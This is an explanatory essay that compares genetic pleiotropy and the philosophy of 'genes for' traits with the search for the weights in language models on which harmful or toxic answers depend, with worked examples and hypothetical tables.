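# Pleiotropy and the Search for the Weights Behind Harmful Behavior in Language Models

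## Genes, weights and parts with many effects

In genetics, pleiotropy means that one gene affects several traits. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, produce text by calculating with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers who want to make these models safer look for the weights on which harmful answers depend, hoping to change those and leave the rest alone. Like genes, those weights may have several effects, and how well this approach can work depends on what else they do.

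In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of a model's weights to zero, which is 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with eight billion. The edited models gave far fewer harmful answers and did almost as well as before on most general tests. But an ordinary language model uses practically all of its weights for every word it produces, so the weights they removed may also help with tax advice or stage dialogue. If they do, it is unclear what it means to call them "the weights for harmful answers". Geneticists ran into the same problem about a century earlier when they spoke of "the gene for" a trait.

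### Weights, neurons and training

A neural network is a long calculation made up of small, similar units called neurons. A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function f, which in the simplest case turns negative sums into zero. With two inputs:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

If the inputs are 3 and 1 and the weights are 2 and −4, the weighted sum is 2 and so is the output. If the second weight is −7 instead, the sum is −1, so the neuron outputs zero. Each weight only scales one number that feeds into another, and its effect on the model's text depends on all the other weights.

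Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input. In a language model, each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from earlier words, and a multi-layer perceptron, which contains the neurons. Both components have many weights. The network represents features, which are properties of the text such as "this is French" or "this is a medical question". A feature often corresponds to a pattern across many neurons rather than to a single neuron. These patterns can overlap, which lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

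The weights start out random, and training, not a programmer, adjusts them. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next word in an enormous quantity of text, and a number called the loss measures how bad its predictions are. The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. It is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The training program then computes the gradient, which lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if only that weight increased slightly. It moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times with new text. No part of this procedure assigns a particular function to any weight, and each weight's final value depends on the steps from all those texts.

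Pretraining yields a model that continues text of almost any kind, including harmful text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a much smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning meant to make the model helpful and keep it from doing harm is usually called alignment training. The model typically learns first from sample conversations, some of which contain refusals of dangerous requests, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and often from scores on its own answers. It learns to refuse some requests, but this is added to what pretraining taught it, and people can still get harmful answers out of such models. Refusing dangerous requests and being able to write harmful answers are therefore separate traits, and an edit can change one without the other.

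### Genes, traits and Plate's word

A gene is a stretch of DNA that typically carries the instructions for making a protein. Many genes come in different versions, called alleles. A person inherits two alleles of each gene, one from each parent. A trait is any observable characteristic of an organism. Zhang (2023), in *Patterns and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy*, gives height, eye color, blood pressure, educational attainment and personality as examples. A language model's traits could include how often it insults people and how well it does arithmetic.

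Genes and weights are only loosely alike, since a gene usually has a product with some chemical activity and a weight is just a number in a sum. The methods for studying them are more similar. To find out what a gene does, geneticists often disable it and see what changes in the organism. Network researchers similarly set a weight or a neuron to zero, which they call ablation or pruning.

The German geneticist Ludwig Plate coined "pleiotropy" in 1910. *Phenotypic screening of low molecular weight compounds is rich ground* (Lipinski and Reaume, 2022) quotes his definition in English: "I call a unit of inheritance pleiotropic if several characteristics are dependent upon it". Plate added that such characteristics always appear together and so may look correlated. Gregor Mendel had described a case in 1866. His peas with brown seed coats also had violet flowers and spots where the leaves meet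 the stem, while those with white seed coats had white flowers and no spots. He attributed all three traits to a single hereditary factor.

Phenylketonuria shows how one gene can have such varied effects. The gene, *PAH*, carries the instructions for an enzyme that converts phenylalanine, a component of most protein in food, into another substance, tyrosine. In people with two faulty copies, the enzyme works badly or not at all. According to MedlinePlus' *Phenylketonuria*, from the US National Library of Medicine, the untreated disorder causes permanent intellectual disability, often seizures and psychiatric disorders, a musty smell, eczema, and skin and hair lighter than the rest of the family's. Espinosa-Cantú, Cruz-Bonilla and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Forms of Multifunctional Proteins in Health and Disease*, trace the disorder's many symptoms to the loss of a single chemical activity.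 That loss leaves the body with too much phenylalanine and too little tyrosine. According to *Scleroderma and scleroderma-like syndromes*, the surplus phenylalanine damages the nervous system, and the shortage of tyrosine leaves the body with less melanin, the pigment of skin and hair.

*PAH* is a gene for an enzyme. It helps prevent seizures and darken hair through that enzyme, so someone who knew the chemistry would not call it a gene for either trait. People still tend to pair each gene with a single trait. *Beyond Mendel* (2026) calls such a pairing "certainly the exception rather than the rule", but adds that the public usually hears about genes in this way.

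How pleiotropic a part looks also depends on how researchers list the traits. Zhang points out that a tree's height and twice its height are obviously not two traits, but that people will disagree about whether the lengths of the left and right arms, or of an arm and a leg, are. In practice, geneticists count everything they have measured and drop only the perfectly correlated pairs. The same problem arises with models. If a researcher lists toxicity, rudeness and hostile tone as three traits, a weight that only makes text nastier counts as pleiotropic, even though it has a single effect.

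### Direct, mediated and spurious pleiotropy

A part can seem to affect two traits for several reasons, and these have different consequences for anyone who wants to change only one trait.

In direct pleiotropy, the part itself has two separate functions. Zhang's example is the human gene for a protein called αB-crystallin. Mutations that shorten the protein are associated with both cataracts and a heart muscle disease, because the gene is active in the eye and the heart and seems to have unrelated functions in each. A possible parallel in networks is a finding by Dreyer and colleagues, described in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026). In an image classifier, which sorts pictures into categories, one neuron responded strongly to pictures of both lipstick and wild boars. The neuron is in the next-to-last layer, one step before the final scores,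 so setting it to zero would probably disturb the recognition of both, although its responses alone don't establish that effect.

In mediated pleiotropy, the part affects one trait, and that trait affects the other. Variants of the gene *FTO* are associated with osteoarthritis, and Hackinger and Zeggini (2017), in *Statistical methods to detect pleiotropy in human complex traits*, explain that the gene affects the joints through body mass. If the link is purely mediated, it should disappear among people of the same body mass. The pruning experiment that opened this section is a likely example in a network. The pruned models' scores fell most on instruction-following tests, and Orgad and colleagues noticed that the models had become too ready to refuse. A model that refuses a harmless instruction fails the test, so some of the removed weights seem to have affected the score through refusal.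 One could find out how much of the loss came from refusals by keeping the pruned model from refusing and seeing whether its scores recover.

Spurious pleiotropy is an error about which part causes an effect. People tend to inherit neighboring stretches of DNA together, so a marker can be associated with two diseases only because it lies near two separate variants, each affecting one disease. Hackinger and Zeggini's classic example is the gene-dense HLA region on chromosome 6. Geneticists have linked it to a range of diseases, mostly of the immune system, but still cannot tell how many of the underlying variants these diseases share.

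A block of neurons in a network can likewise look pleiotropic when no neuron in it is. Suppose a researcher switches off a block of a hundred neurons, and the model insults people less but also gets worse at French. One neuron in the block may have mattered for insults and a different one for French. The choice of examples can also cause the error. If the toxic sentences used for the search are nearly all in slang, the search will turn up weights that matter for slang and have no particular connection with insults. The size of the part matters too. A whole network, treated as a single part, affects every trait it has, so calling it pleiotropic is true but not useful.

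The vocabulary in genetics is less settled than these definitions suggest. Many geneticists call direct pleiotropy "horizontal" and mediated pleiotropy "vertical". In the 1930s the biologist Hans Grüneberg used "spurious" for cases in which a single gene product sets off a series of effects, which biologists now regard as real pleiotropy. Phenylketonuria can be classified as direct or mediated, depending on what counts as a trait. If the level of phenylalanine in the blood counts, it mediates the brain damage. The pleiotropy is direct if only symptoms such as seizures and pale hair count, since neither of these causes the other.

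Woodward, Thorp and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging pleiotropy for the improved treatment of psychiatric disorders*, explain how this difference affects drug treatment. If one disorder causes another, treating the first will also change the second, but only in patients who have the first. If a gene affects both directly, a drug aimed at that mechanism may help with one disorder and worsen the other, depending on the direction of each effect. Much the same should hold for edits to a model. If an edit causes a side effect by making the model refuse too much, the side effect may go away once developers bring refusals back down. If the edited weight serves two functions, developers would have to restore the lost one by some other means. If the edit merely also changed a neighboring part, a more precise edit should be enough.

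### Many traits per part, many parts per trait

Pleiotropy is easy to confuse with its reverse, polygenicity, in which many genes affect one trait. Height is an extreme case. According to *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases*, a study of 5.4 million people found 12,111 DNA variants associated with differences in height. Most of them can have only a tiny effect.

A trait can be polygenic while the genes behind it are pleiotropic. Two genes that Hackinger and Zeggini discuss are enough to show it:

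| Gene | Body mass | Osteoarthritis | Migraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FTO* | affects | affects, by way of body mass | – |
| *ASTN2* | – | affects | affects |

Each row has more than one entry, so each gene is pleiotropic. The osteoarthritis column also has more than one entry, so the disease is polygenic. A dash means only that the example includes no such effect, not that anyone has ruled one out. A similar table could describe a language model, with weights as the rows and insults, refusals and French grammar as the columns.

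Polygenicity also tends to produce pleiotropy. If fifty traits each depend on a hundred of the same thousand parts, there are 5,000 dependencies, so the average part affects five traits. In general, if m traits each depend on k of n parts, the average part affects mk/n traits. *HOPS*, a study that scored human DNA variants for pleiotropy, found evidence for the related idea that cells are such densely connected networks that a disturbance anywhere in them slightly affects many traits. The overlap looks considerable in language models as well. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) reports that in a middle layer of one model, few neurons were specialists, and most contributed to many patterns of text, topics and languages.

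Removing a polygenic trait requires changing many parts, because changing one achieves little. If those parts are pleiotropic, each change may also disturb something else. It therefore matters that the pruning experiment needed so few weights. Editing one in every 100,000 weights has fewer chances to do damage than editing one in every ten, though a small edit in the wrong place can still do a lot of harm.

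### Three questions about "weights for toxicity"

The phrase "weights for toxicity" might mean that changing these weights changes how toxic the text is, that training left them as they are because they helped produce toxic text, or that they do nothing except help produce toxic text. A large share of a model's weights might qualify under the loosest of these meanings, and perhaps none under the strictest. A phrase of this kind can still have a clear but modest meaning. "The gene for phenylketonuria" means that people with two faulty copies of the gene get the disorder unless treatment prevents it, not that the gene's function is to cause the disorder.

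Whether such weights exist is a separate question that experiments have to answer. The phrase "a gene for height" makes sense, but no single gene accounts for most of the differences in height between people. Orgad and colleagues claim "necessity but not sufficiency" in their own experiment, meaning that harmful answers depend on the weights they removed, but a model left with only those weights collapses. So harmful answers can depend on certain weights even if no self-contained piece of the network produces them.

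Even if the weights behind a harmful behavior exist and have been found, it may not be possible to edit them cleanly. A behavior is separable if an edit can reduce it with little harm to other behaviors, and entangled if that harm grows in proportion to the reduction. A correct list of the weights involved is not enough to determine which is the case. A clean remedy also doesn't have to change the part itself. The standard treatment for phenylketonuria, a diet low in phenylalanine, leaves the faulty gene unchanged and acts on the substance that does most of the harm. The kind of edit matters as well. Zhang notes that a mutation that disables a gene presumably ends everything the gene does, whereas a milder one may impair its function only in part. Setting a weight to zero is like disabling a gene, and if it damages useful behavior, a smaller change to the same weight might work better.

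## What it can mean to say that a gene or a weight is "for" something

Philosophers of biology have long disagreed about when a gene is "for" a trait. On the most permissive view, a gene is for a trait if changing the gene changes the trait. A stricter view also requires that natural selection preserved the gene because of that effect. Some philosophers see little use in the phrase, and others treat it as a matter of degree. Each position has a counterpart for weights, and a weight may be "for" toxicity under one but not another.

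### Making a difference

Fruit flies with two copies of a certain gene variant have purple eyes, while a single ordinary copy of the gene is enough for red eyes. When collaborators of the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan crossed red-eyed females with purple-eyed males, all the offspring had red eyes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Genetics*, geneticists could explain this pattern without knowing what genes consist of or how they color an eye. They only had to assume that a difference in the gene causes a difference in eye color, given the fly's other genes and its surroundings.

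On this reading, "a gene for purple eyes" is a difference-maker, meaning that swapping one variant for the other changes the eye color if everything else stays the same. The gene doesn't produce purple eyes by itself, because making red pigment takes many genes acting along branching pathways.

The best-known defender of such a reading is the biologist Richard Dawkins. On his view, as *Genes 'for' Phenotypes* (Kaplan and Pigliucci, 2001) describes it, finding a gene statistically associated with differences in a trait amounts to finding a gene for that trait. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Dawkins applied this even to reading, which everyone has to learn. Suppose a variant of some gene causes a brain lesion that leaves a person unable to read but otherwise normal. The usual version of that gene would then count as a gene for reading. In 1988, the philosophers Kim Sterelny and Philip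 Kitcher gave a more careful definition, under which a place on a chromosome affects a trait if replacing one allele there with another would change the trait in "standard environments".

By analogy, a weight is for toxicity if changing it would change how toxic the model's text is on standard prompts, with all other weights held fixed. But a gene usually has a limited number of alleles in circulation, and a weight could have any value at all. The result can depend on which value replaces the old one. The neuron in the previous section had inputs 3 and 1 and weights 2 and −4, so its output was 2. Here are its outputs for three values of the second weight, with those inputs and with the inputs swapped:

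| Second weight | Output for inputs 3 and 1 | Output for inputs 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (as trained) | 2 | 0 |
| 0 (deleted) | 6 | 2 |
| −7 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that a higher output from this neuron makes insults more likely. Deleting the weight then increases the chance of an insult, which shows that the trained value was reducing it. But for the first pair of inputs, changing the weight to −7 makes insults less likely, which shows that the trained value was increasing the chance. Both conclusions are correct, because they compare the trained value with different alternatives. For the second pair of inputs, the change to −7 makes no difference. A claim that a weight affects toxicity therefore has to specify which value the trained one is being compared with, and on what inputs.

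### Which prompts are standard

Kaplan and Pigliucci doubt that anyone can say which environments are standard, or why those should have priority. The doubt is more serious for language models. A weight's environment includes the prompt, the conversation so far, any instructions from the developer, and the rule that picks each word from the model's probabilities. The other weights correspond to a gene's genetic background. A fly's food and temperature vary too, but the uses of a model vary more. People ask the same model to write condolence letters and fix software, and some try to provoke it into saying something awful.

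Suppose a model gives toxic answers to 30 percent of test prompts written to provoke insults, but to only one in 10,000 ordinary prompts, and that deleting a certain weight halves both rates. A researcher would see the rate on the test prompts fall to 15 percent, but in a sample of a thousand ordinary answers would probably see no toxic answers before or after the deletion. The weight would look important only on the test prompts. Which set of prompts is the right one depends on whether the researcher is worried about ordinary users or people trying to misuse the model, and that can't be determined by examining the model.

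Even a perfect association may hold only in the environments researchers have studied. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *The Developmental Systems Alternative*, illustrate this with phenylketonuria. Among people on an ordinary diet, the mutation accounts for 100 percent of the variance between those who have the resulting intellectual disability and those who don't. But a low-phenylalanine diet prevents most of the harm. The 100 percent figure applies to a population in which nobody was on that diet, and it doesn't measure how hard the trait is to change without changing the gene.

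They also point out that a uniform environment raises the share of variance that genes account for. A narrow set of test prompts should likewise raise the share that weights account for. Suppose a group of models differ only in which weights researchers have deleted, and these deletions contribute 4 units of variance in toxicity scores. If differences between prompts contribute another 12, and the two simply add up, the deletions account for 4/16, or 25 percent. If the prompts are near-copies and contribute only 1 unit, the same deletions account for 4/5, or 80 percent.

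Another difficulty is that too many weights qualify. Deleting a weight that the model needs for grammar may reduce insults, because garbled text rarely contains insults. The psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler gives a similar example in *A Gene for...* (2005). If someone removed two feet of the hydraulic cable that connects a jumbo jet's cockpit to its wing flaps, the plane couldn't take off, but Kendler expects that most people would hesitate to call it a cable for flying.

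### What selection preserved

Kaplan and Pigliucci conclude that difference-making doesn't establish what a gene is for. A current may erode a beach, and a scientist may know exactly how, but the current isn't *for* eroding the beach. Likewise, whatever functions Dawkins's imagined variant may have, causing dyslexia is surely not one of them. In biology, they argue, only natural selection can give "what is it for?" a meaningful answer. On their account, a gene is for a trait only if its effect on that trait explains why the gene has persisted in the population in recent evolutionary history. Such an effect is the gene's selected function. They adapt this account from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" theory of functions.

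One of their candidates is a human variant called FY-0. About 87 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa have it, and it is almost absent in populations with no history of malaria. People with the variant lack a substance called FY, without which one of the malaria parasites has trouble multiplying, so FY-0 seems to be for partial resistance to malaria. Kaplan and Pigliucci call it a gene for malaria resistance only tentatively, because they would like four kinds of evidence. The gene should be statistically associated with the trait. Biologists should know the main chemical and developmental steps from gene to trait. Selection should have acted on the trait in the recent past, and this selection should explain why the gene is still there. They accept that a gene can rarely, if ever, fully meet all four conditions, and they would still cautiously call some genes "for" a trait. But if the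 only evidence is a statistical association, however strong, they would call the gene only "associated with" the trait. Reading does not meet the conditions about selection, because selection probably never acted on it directly.

The sickle-cell allele illustrates this distinction for a gene with several effects. It is a version of a hemoglobin gene, and hemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The altered hemoglobin carries oxygen less well, but it can also change the shape of red blood cells in a way that stops the malaria parasite from reproducing. One copy of the allele gives a person some protection and mild anemia, and two copies cause a severe disease. In the difference-making sense, the allele is for both malaria resistance and anemia. On Kaplan and Pigliucci's account, it is not a gene for anemia, because selection preserved it despite that effect. They describe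 it as a gene for gas exchange that partly evolved into a gene for malaria resistance.

A gene can also lose its function. Alleles that cause cystic fibrosis in people who inherit two of them may protect people who inherit only one against typhoid fever. If so, the alleles may once have been for resistance to typhoid. In most Western populations typhoid has not been a serious threat for some time, and the alleles probably persist through inertia. According to Kaplan and Pigliucci, they are now for nothing. A gene can have more than one function. *Beyond Mendel* describes fruit-fly genes that lay out the body from head to tail in the embryo and later regulate the development of neurons that control movement. Both effects could be selected functions.

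The account is most useful where disabling a gene has many effects. The fruit-fly gene *hsp90* helps protect the fly's development from heat. When a mutation or a chemical impairs its protein, abnormalities appear in nearly every part of the adult body, and which ones appear depends on variation in the fly's other genes that the intact protein had masked. Kaplan and Pigliucci accept only that *hsp90* is for buffering development against heat, whereas someone who listed the effects of disabling it might call it a gene for normal wings, normal eyes and much else. They also deny that it is for storing hidden variation, even though that variation may matter a great deal to later evolution, because selection can't preserve a gene for benefits that haven't occurred yet.

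An experiment with yeast suggests that many effects of removing a gene are unrelated to its selected function. In *Decoupling gene functions from knockout effects by evolutionary analyses*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) deleted the gene *HAP4*. Its protein regulates other genes, mainly ones involved in the work of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. The deletion changed the activity of 195 other genes. Of these, 65 took part in related processes that fit the known role of *HAP4*, and the other 130 were scattered across the cell's activities. The changes were about equally large in both groups, so the size of a change did not show whether it was related to the gene's normal work.

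The researchers then bred 24 strains with mixed genetic backgrounds, half with *HAP4* and half without. In this population, 17 of the 65 clustered changes still depended detectably on *HAP4*, compared with one of the 130 scattered changes. In a related species of yeast, deleting the gene reproduced 18 of the clustered changes and seven of the scattered ones. Liu and colleagues infer that most of the scattered effects are ad hoc reactions to losing the gene, which selection never shaped. The clustered changes recurred more often, but most of them still failed to recur in each test, and recurrence is only indirect evidence of selection.

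Something similar probably happens in networks. Deleting a weight may give later layers inputs they never received in training, and some of the resulting behavior may be a reaction to the damage. Researchers could borrow the yeast design by deleting the same weights in several models fine-tuned from one pretrained model. Effects that appear in all of them would be more likely to reflect what the weights normally do than effects that appear in only one.

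### Whether training counts as selection

Natural selection needs a population of organisms that differ from one another, some of which leave more offspring than others. Ordinary training involves a single network that leaves no offspring, so if selected functions require literal selection among rivals, its weights have no selected functions.

But Kaplan and Pigliucci need selection for a particular purpose, which is to explain why a part is there by what it does, and training can do this too. At each step, the training program replaces a weight w with

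w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss would rise if only w increased, and η is a small number that sets the step size. If w is 2, the rate is 0.5 and η is 0.01, the new value is 1.995. The weight moves because of its own effect on the loss, with the other weights held fixed. This link between effect and persistence is tighter than in evolution, where a useless gene can spread because it sits next to a useful one. It is also looser in one way, because the gradient predicts the consequence of a small change not yet made, whereas selection works on the consequences of variants that actually existed.

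Training also has an analogue of inertia. Some weights may stay near their random starting values because they hardly affect the loss. Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight that stays large in spite of this usually does so because the loss keeps pushing it back up, which comes close to what Kaplan and Pigliucci mean by maintenance. Their four conditions then translate fairly directly:

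| Condition for a gene | Counterpart for a weight |
|---|---|
| The gene is associated with the trait | Changes in the weight go with changes in the behavior |
| Biologists know the main steps from gene to trait | Researchers can trace the calculation from the weight to the words |
| Selection recently acted on the trait | Training rewarded the behavior |
| That selection explains why the gene persists | That reward explains the weight's present value |

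The third condition makes it hard to call any weights "weights for toxicity". Pretraining rewards a model for predicting almost every kind of text. Some of that text is toxic, so the model does better if it can predict insults, but it also has to predict recipes, court judgments and complaints about insults. The reason training kept a weight therefore depends on which text the weight helped the model predict.

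This can be put in numbers. Imagine that 1 percent of the training text is toxic, and that having a certain weight, compared with having a zero in its place, lowers the loss by 0.5 per word on toxic text and by 0.001 per word on everything else. The average benefit is

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.005 + 0.00099 ≈ 0.006

About five-sixths of the benefit comes from toxic text, which is some reason to say that training kept the weight for predicting such text. If the benefit on everything else were 0.01 per word, toxic text would supply only about a third of the total, even though the weight would still help fifty times as much on each toxic word as on each other word. A weight can therefore look specialized in toxic text but get most of its benefit from ordinary text. A comparison made at the end of training is only a rough guide to what shaped the weight along the way. Developers can save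 copies of a model during training and repeat the comparison on each, which evolutionary biologists cannot do with extinct ancestors.

Even if nearly all the benefit does come from toxic text, it isn't obvious how to describe the function. During pretraining, the model assigns probabilities to the words of insults that somebody else wrote. When the finished model writes, a program picks words according to the probabilities the model assigns, so an ability to predict hostile text is also an ability to produce it, even though training rewarded the prediction.

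Kaplan and Pigliucci use *phyB*, a gene of the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana*, to show how hard it can be to say what a gene is for. Its protein responds to the ratio of red to far-red light. When other plants are close by, that ratio falls, and the plant grows taller, branches less and flowers sooner. One could say *phyB* is for sensing light, for triggering a hormone or for coping with shade. Sensing light can't be its whole function, since plants gain nothing from the information unless they use it. But it would be absurd to say the gene is for everything that follows. Kaplan and Pigliucci conclude that such functions are fuzzy and change over time.

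A weight's function can likewise be described as raising the score of a particular word, predicting hostile passages, or lowering the loss. Lowering the loss is too general to be informative, because training keeps every useful weight for that reason, much as every selected gene contributes to survival and reproduction. The best description is probably that the weight is for predicting hostile passages. Toxic answers to users are then a further effect, which appears when people put the model to a different use.

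Alignment training complicates the history again. It penalizes toxic answers, so if a weight that helps produce them keeps its value, this can't be because alignment training rewarded its toxic effect. The weight may persist through inertia, like the cystic fibrosis alleles, or it may have taken on a new function. For example, a weight that pretraining kept because it helped predict insults might now help the model recognize and decline insulting requests. Kaplan and Pigliucci's emphasis on *recent* history would then make it a weight for recognizing those requests.

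### Doing without the phrase

Some critics, from a school called developmental systems theory, think that the search for what a gene is for starts from a false picture of development. The founding text is Susan Oyama's *The Ontogeny of Information* (1985). Sterelny and Griffiths explain the school's argument. Organisms inherit much more than genes. For example, a fire-ant queen raised in a colony with a certain "culture", maintained by chemical signals, founds colonies of the same kind, and researchers can change the outcome by moving eggs between colonies. All traits develop from genes together with many other factors. Genes could still be special if they alone carried information about the finished organism, but the critics argue that other factors carry such information in whatever sense genes do.

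Sterelny and Griffiths hold that the distinction between a signal's source and its background conditions reflects our interests and is not a fact about the physical world. Whether a doorbell rings, for example, depends on the button, the battery and the wiring. People treat the button as the source and the rest as background conditions because they are interested in visitors. An electrician testing the battery could hold the button down and treat the battery as the source.

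Similarly, toxic text depends on the prompt, the weights and the rule for picking words. Researchers who edit weights hold the prompts fixed, so they find "weights for toxicity". A company that rents a model and can't change its weights will vary the prompts instead, and may find prompts that lead to toxicity.

Oyama's alternative picture also suits language models rather well. She holds that an embryo contains no plan of the adult. Sterelny and Griffiths compare this with a theory of how rats remember a maze, in which the rat has no map in its brain but has learned to respond to cues that let it reconstruct the route when it is in the maze. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word becomes part of the input for the next. A hostile paragraph doesn't have to exist anywhere in the weights beforehand. It may take shape as the model responds to a hostile prompt and then to its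 own first hostile words.

Kaplan and Pigliucci accept much of this but not the conclusion that people should give up the phrase. They read the developmental systems theorists as mainly trying to remove genes from their privileged place in accounts of development and evolution. That aim can succeed even if a few genes are for particular traits. "FY-0 is for malaria resistance" doesn't imply that FY-0 works alone or that it contains a plan for a resistant person, and the phrase is misleading only when people read such claims into it.

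Another reply is that causes can be unequal even if all of them are necessary. A keyboard and a power cord both affect what appears on a computer's screen, but only the keyboard lets someone choose the words. Philosophers call a cause specific if its many different settings lead to many different effects. *Causal Specificity, Biological Possibility and Non-parity* applies this idea to cells. Changing a DNA sequence could in principle produce any protein chain of a given length, whereas changing RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, can only affect whether a cell makes a protein and how fast. Genes would then have a special role, at least in determining the makeup of proteins.

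The argument is awkward for weights, because in a finished model the prompt works much more like the keyboard. A user can get a sonnet, a tax calculation or an insult by changing the prompt, while a researcher who changes one weight can usually make some outputs only a little more or less likely. If specificity is what makes a cause important, the prompt is a more important cause than any single weight. The comparison is different for the weights taken together, since retraining all of them can change what the model does with every prompt.

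### A matter of degree

Kendler's essay on the search for genes "for" schizophrenia, depression and other psychiatric disorders treats these disagreements more as matters of degree. He suggests that it may be appropriate to call a gene "for" a disorder if the two have a strong and specific association in all known environments, and if the pathway between them is short or well understood. He also asks whether the disorder is the right level at which to describe what the gene does.

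Kendler measures strength with the odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of cases in which it happens divided by the number in which it doesn't, and the odds ratio is the odds with some factor divided by the odds without it. The ratio is infinite for a disorder such as Huntington's disease, which everyone with the mutation gets if they live long enough and nobody else gets, so Kendler uses 100 as a stand-in. The ratio is about 20 for heavy smoking and one form of lung cancer. In the pooled studies available to him, individual genes had odds ratios between 1.07 and 1.57 for psychiatric disorders, with a median of about 1.3.

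The same measure works for weights. If 20 of 1,000 answers are toxic with a weight in place and 10 of 1,000 without it, the odds ratio is (20/980) ÷ (10/990), or about 2.0.

Specificity means something different here than in the keyboard example. Kendler asks whether a gene affects only one disorder and whether that disorder depends on only one gene. Genes linked to psychiatric disorders do poorly on both criteria. Variants of one serotonin receptor gene, for instance, may raise the risk of schizophrenia, bulimia and anorexia. A weight that matters for insults fails the first part of this test if it also matters for French grammar, and the second if thousands of other weights matter for insults too.

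An association is noncontingent if it doesn't depend on other factors. A weight's association with a behavior is contingent if the weight matters only after a rude prompt, or only until the next round of fine-tuning. The hydraulic cable is a bad candidate because its pathway is long. The same is often true of a weight in an early layer, because most of the calculation happens between that weight and the choice of a word.

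The subtlest question is at what level to describe the effect. Kendler imagines a gene that controls perfect pitch, in a world where people with perfect pitch especially enjoy Mozart. It would be better science to say that this gene affects pitch perception than to call it a gene for liking Mozart, because the first description also predicts how its carriers will respond to Haydn and Brahms. Similarly, suppose that deleting a weight reduces insults because the model stops addressing the reader as "you". Calling it a weight for insults would be true, but calling it a weight for addressing the reader would be more informative, because that also predicts that the model will have trouble writing love letters and assembly instructions without it.

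Kendler concludes, with varying confidence, that psychiatric genes fail all five tests. He notes that people say "a gene for depression" but never "an environment for depression", although a severe life event such as a romantic breakup raises the risk far more than any of the genes he reviews. He takes this as a sign that people credit genes with a special causal power. Users of language models show less of this bias, since "a prompt for writing limericks" sounds normal.

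### Whether toxicity is a trait

All these accounts require a trait that the weight is for, and toxicity is a strange trait because whether words are toxic depends on who says them to whom and how a reader takes them. "You are a worthless idiot" is an insult in reply to a question about train times, but it may be evidence in a court report, dialogue in a novel, or an example of what not to say in a guide for schoolteachers.

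Researchers usually can't ask a panel of readers about every answer, so they often rely on a program that scores text for toxicity. Suppose the program flags 100 of a model's answers, of which 60 insult the user, 25 quote somebody else's insult and 15 report on abuse. After an edit to the model, the program flags 75. The edit may have prevented 25 insults, or it may have prevented none and made the model worse at quoting. Measured "toxicity" falls by a quarter in either case, so someone has to read the answers to find out which happened.

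Toxicity can be real and still depend on human judgment, as many useful categories do. A difference-making claim requires only a trait that people can measure reasonably consistently. A researcher can avoid most of the problems with "toxic" by replacing it with a narrower description that other people can check, such as "an answer that at least four of five raters consider insulting to the user".

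A selected function requires more. If training kept a weight for its effect on toxicity, something in training must have responded to toxicity. The pretraining loss doesn't, because it is calculated the same way whether the next word belongs to a threat or to a police report of one. It responds to things that tend to accompany toxicity, such as slurs, an angry tone and contempt for the reader. A network may learn to represent any of these without representing the category the researchers have in mind.

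Alignment training is different because human judgments of whether an answer is offensive can directly influence it. Developers trained models to avoid what raters found toxic and, except in deliberate experiments, had little reason to reward models for producing it. The selected-function account therefore supports talk of weights for *avoiding* toxicity better than talk of weights for toxicity.

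### Four invented weights

The verdicts can diverge widely, as a hypothetical model shows. It gives toxic answers to 10 percent of a set of provoking prompts, labels other people's messages as toxic or harmless with 90 percent accuracy, and writes grammatical sentences 98 percent of the time. A researcher deletes four weights, one at a time, restoring each before deleting the next. To make the arithmetic easy to follow, the effects are much larger than one weight among billions would normally have.

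| Deleted weight | Toxic answers | Accuracy in detecting toxicity | Grammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 90% | 98% |
| A | 4% | 90% | 98% |
| B | 4% | 65% | 98% |
| C | 3% | 60% | 40% |
| D | 22% | 70% | 98% |

Deleting the weights doesn't by itself show what training kept them for, so suppose the researcher also knows their history. Training gave A its present value almost entirely because it helped predict hostile passages. B helped predict both hostile passages and text that discusses hostility, such as advice columns and moderators' decisions, about equally. C helped predict sentences of every kind. D barely mattered in pretraining and got its present value in alignment training, when raters marked down offensive answers.

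| Weight | Difference-making | Selected function | Graded criteria, for toxic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | For toxic answers | For predicting hostile text | Fairly good candidate |
| B | For toxic answers and detection | For handling hostility as a topic | Weaker, since it has two effects |
| C | For all three | For forming sentences | Poor, despite the largest reduction |
| D | For toxic answers (it reduces them) and detection | For avoiding offensive answers | Poor, since it holds them back |

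In the difference-making sense, all four are "for" toxic answers, including D, which reduces them. Similarly, one gene can be "for" both purple and red eyes, depending on the variant. An engineer would therefore want to know the direction of each effect before deleting everything on a list of "weights for toxicity."

The odds ratio is about 2.7 for A and B and 3.6 for C, so a researcher who ranked the weights by strength alone would put C at the top. Only the damage to grammar shows that this ranking is misleading. On the selected-function account, C is like the hydraulic cable, and the drop in toxic answers is a by-product of the model writing fewer grammatical sentences. B is the hardest to classify. It can be described as having two functions, or as having the single function of representing hostility, which the model uses both to write insults and to detect them. The second description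 explains more, and it also implies that removing B to prevent insults will make the model somewhat worse at moderation.

A developmental systems theorist would say that each of the four alters what the model writes, given these prompts and all the other weights, and that calling it "for" one of the results adds nothing to the facts in the first table. That seems right about the deletions. But the table doesn't include the weights' histories, and without them it is harder to guess which effects would persist with different prompts or after more training.

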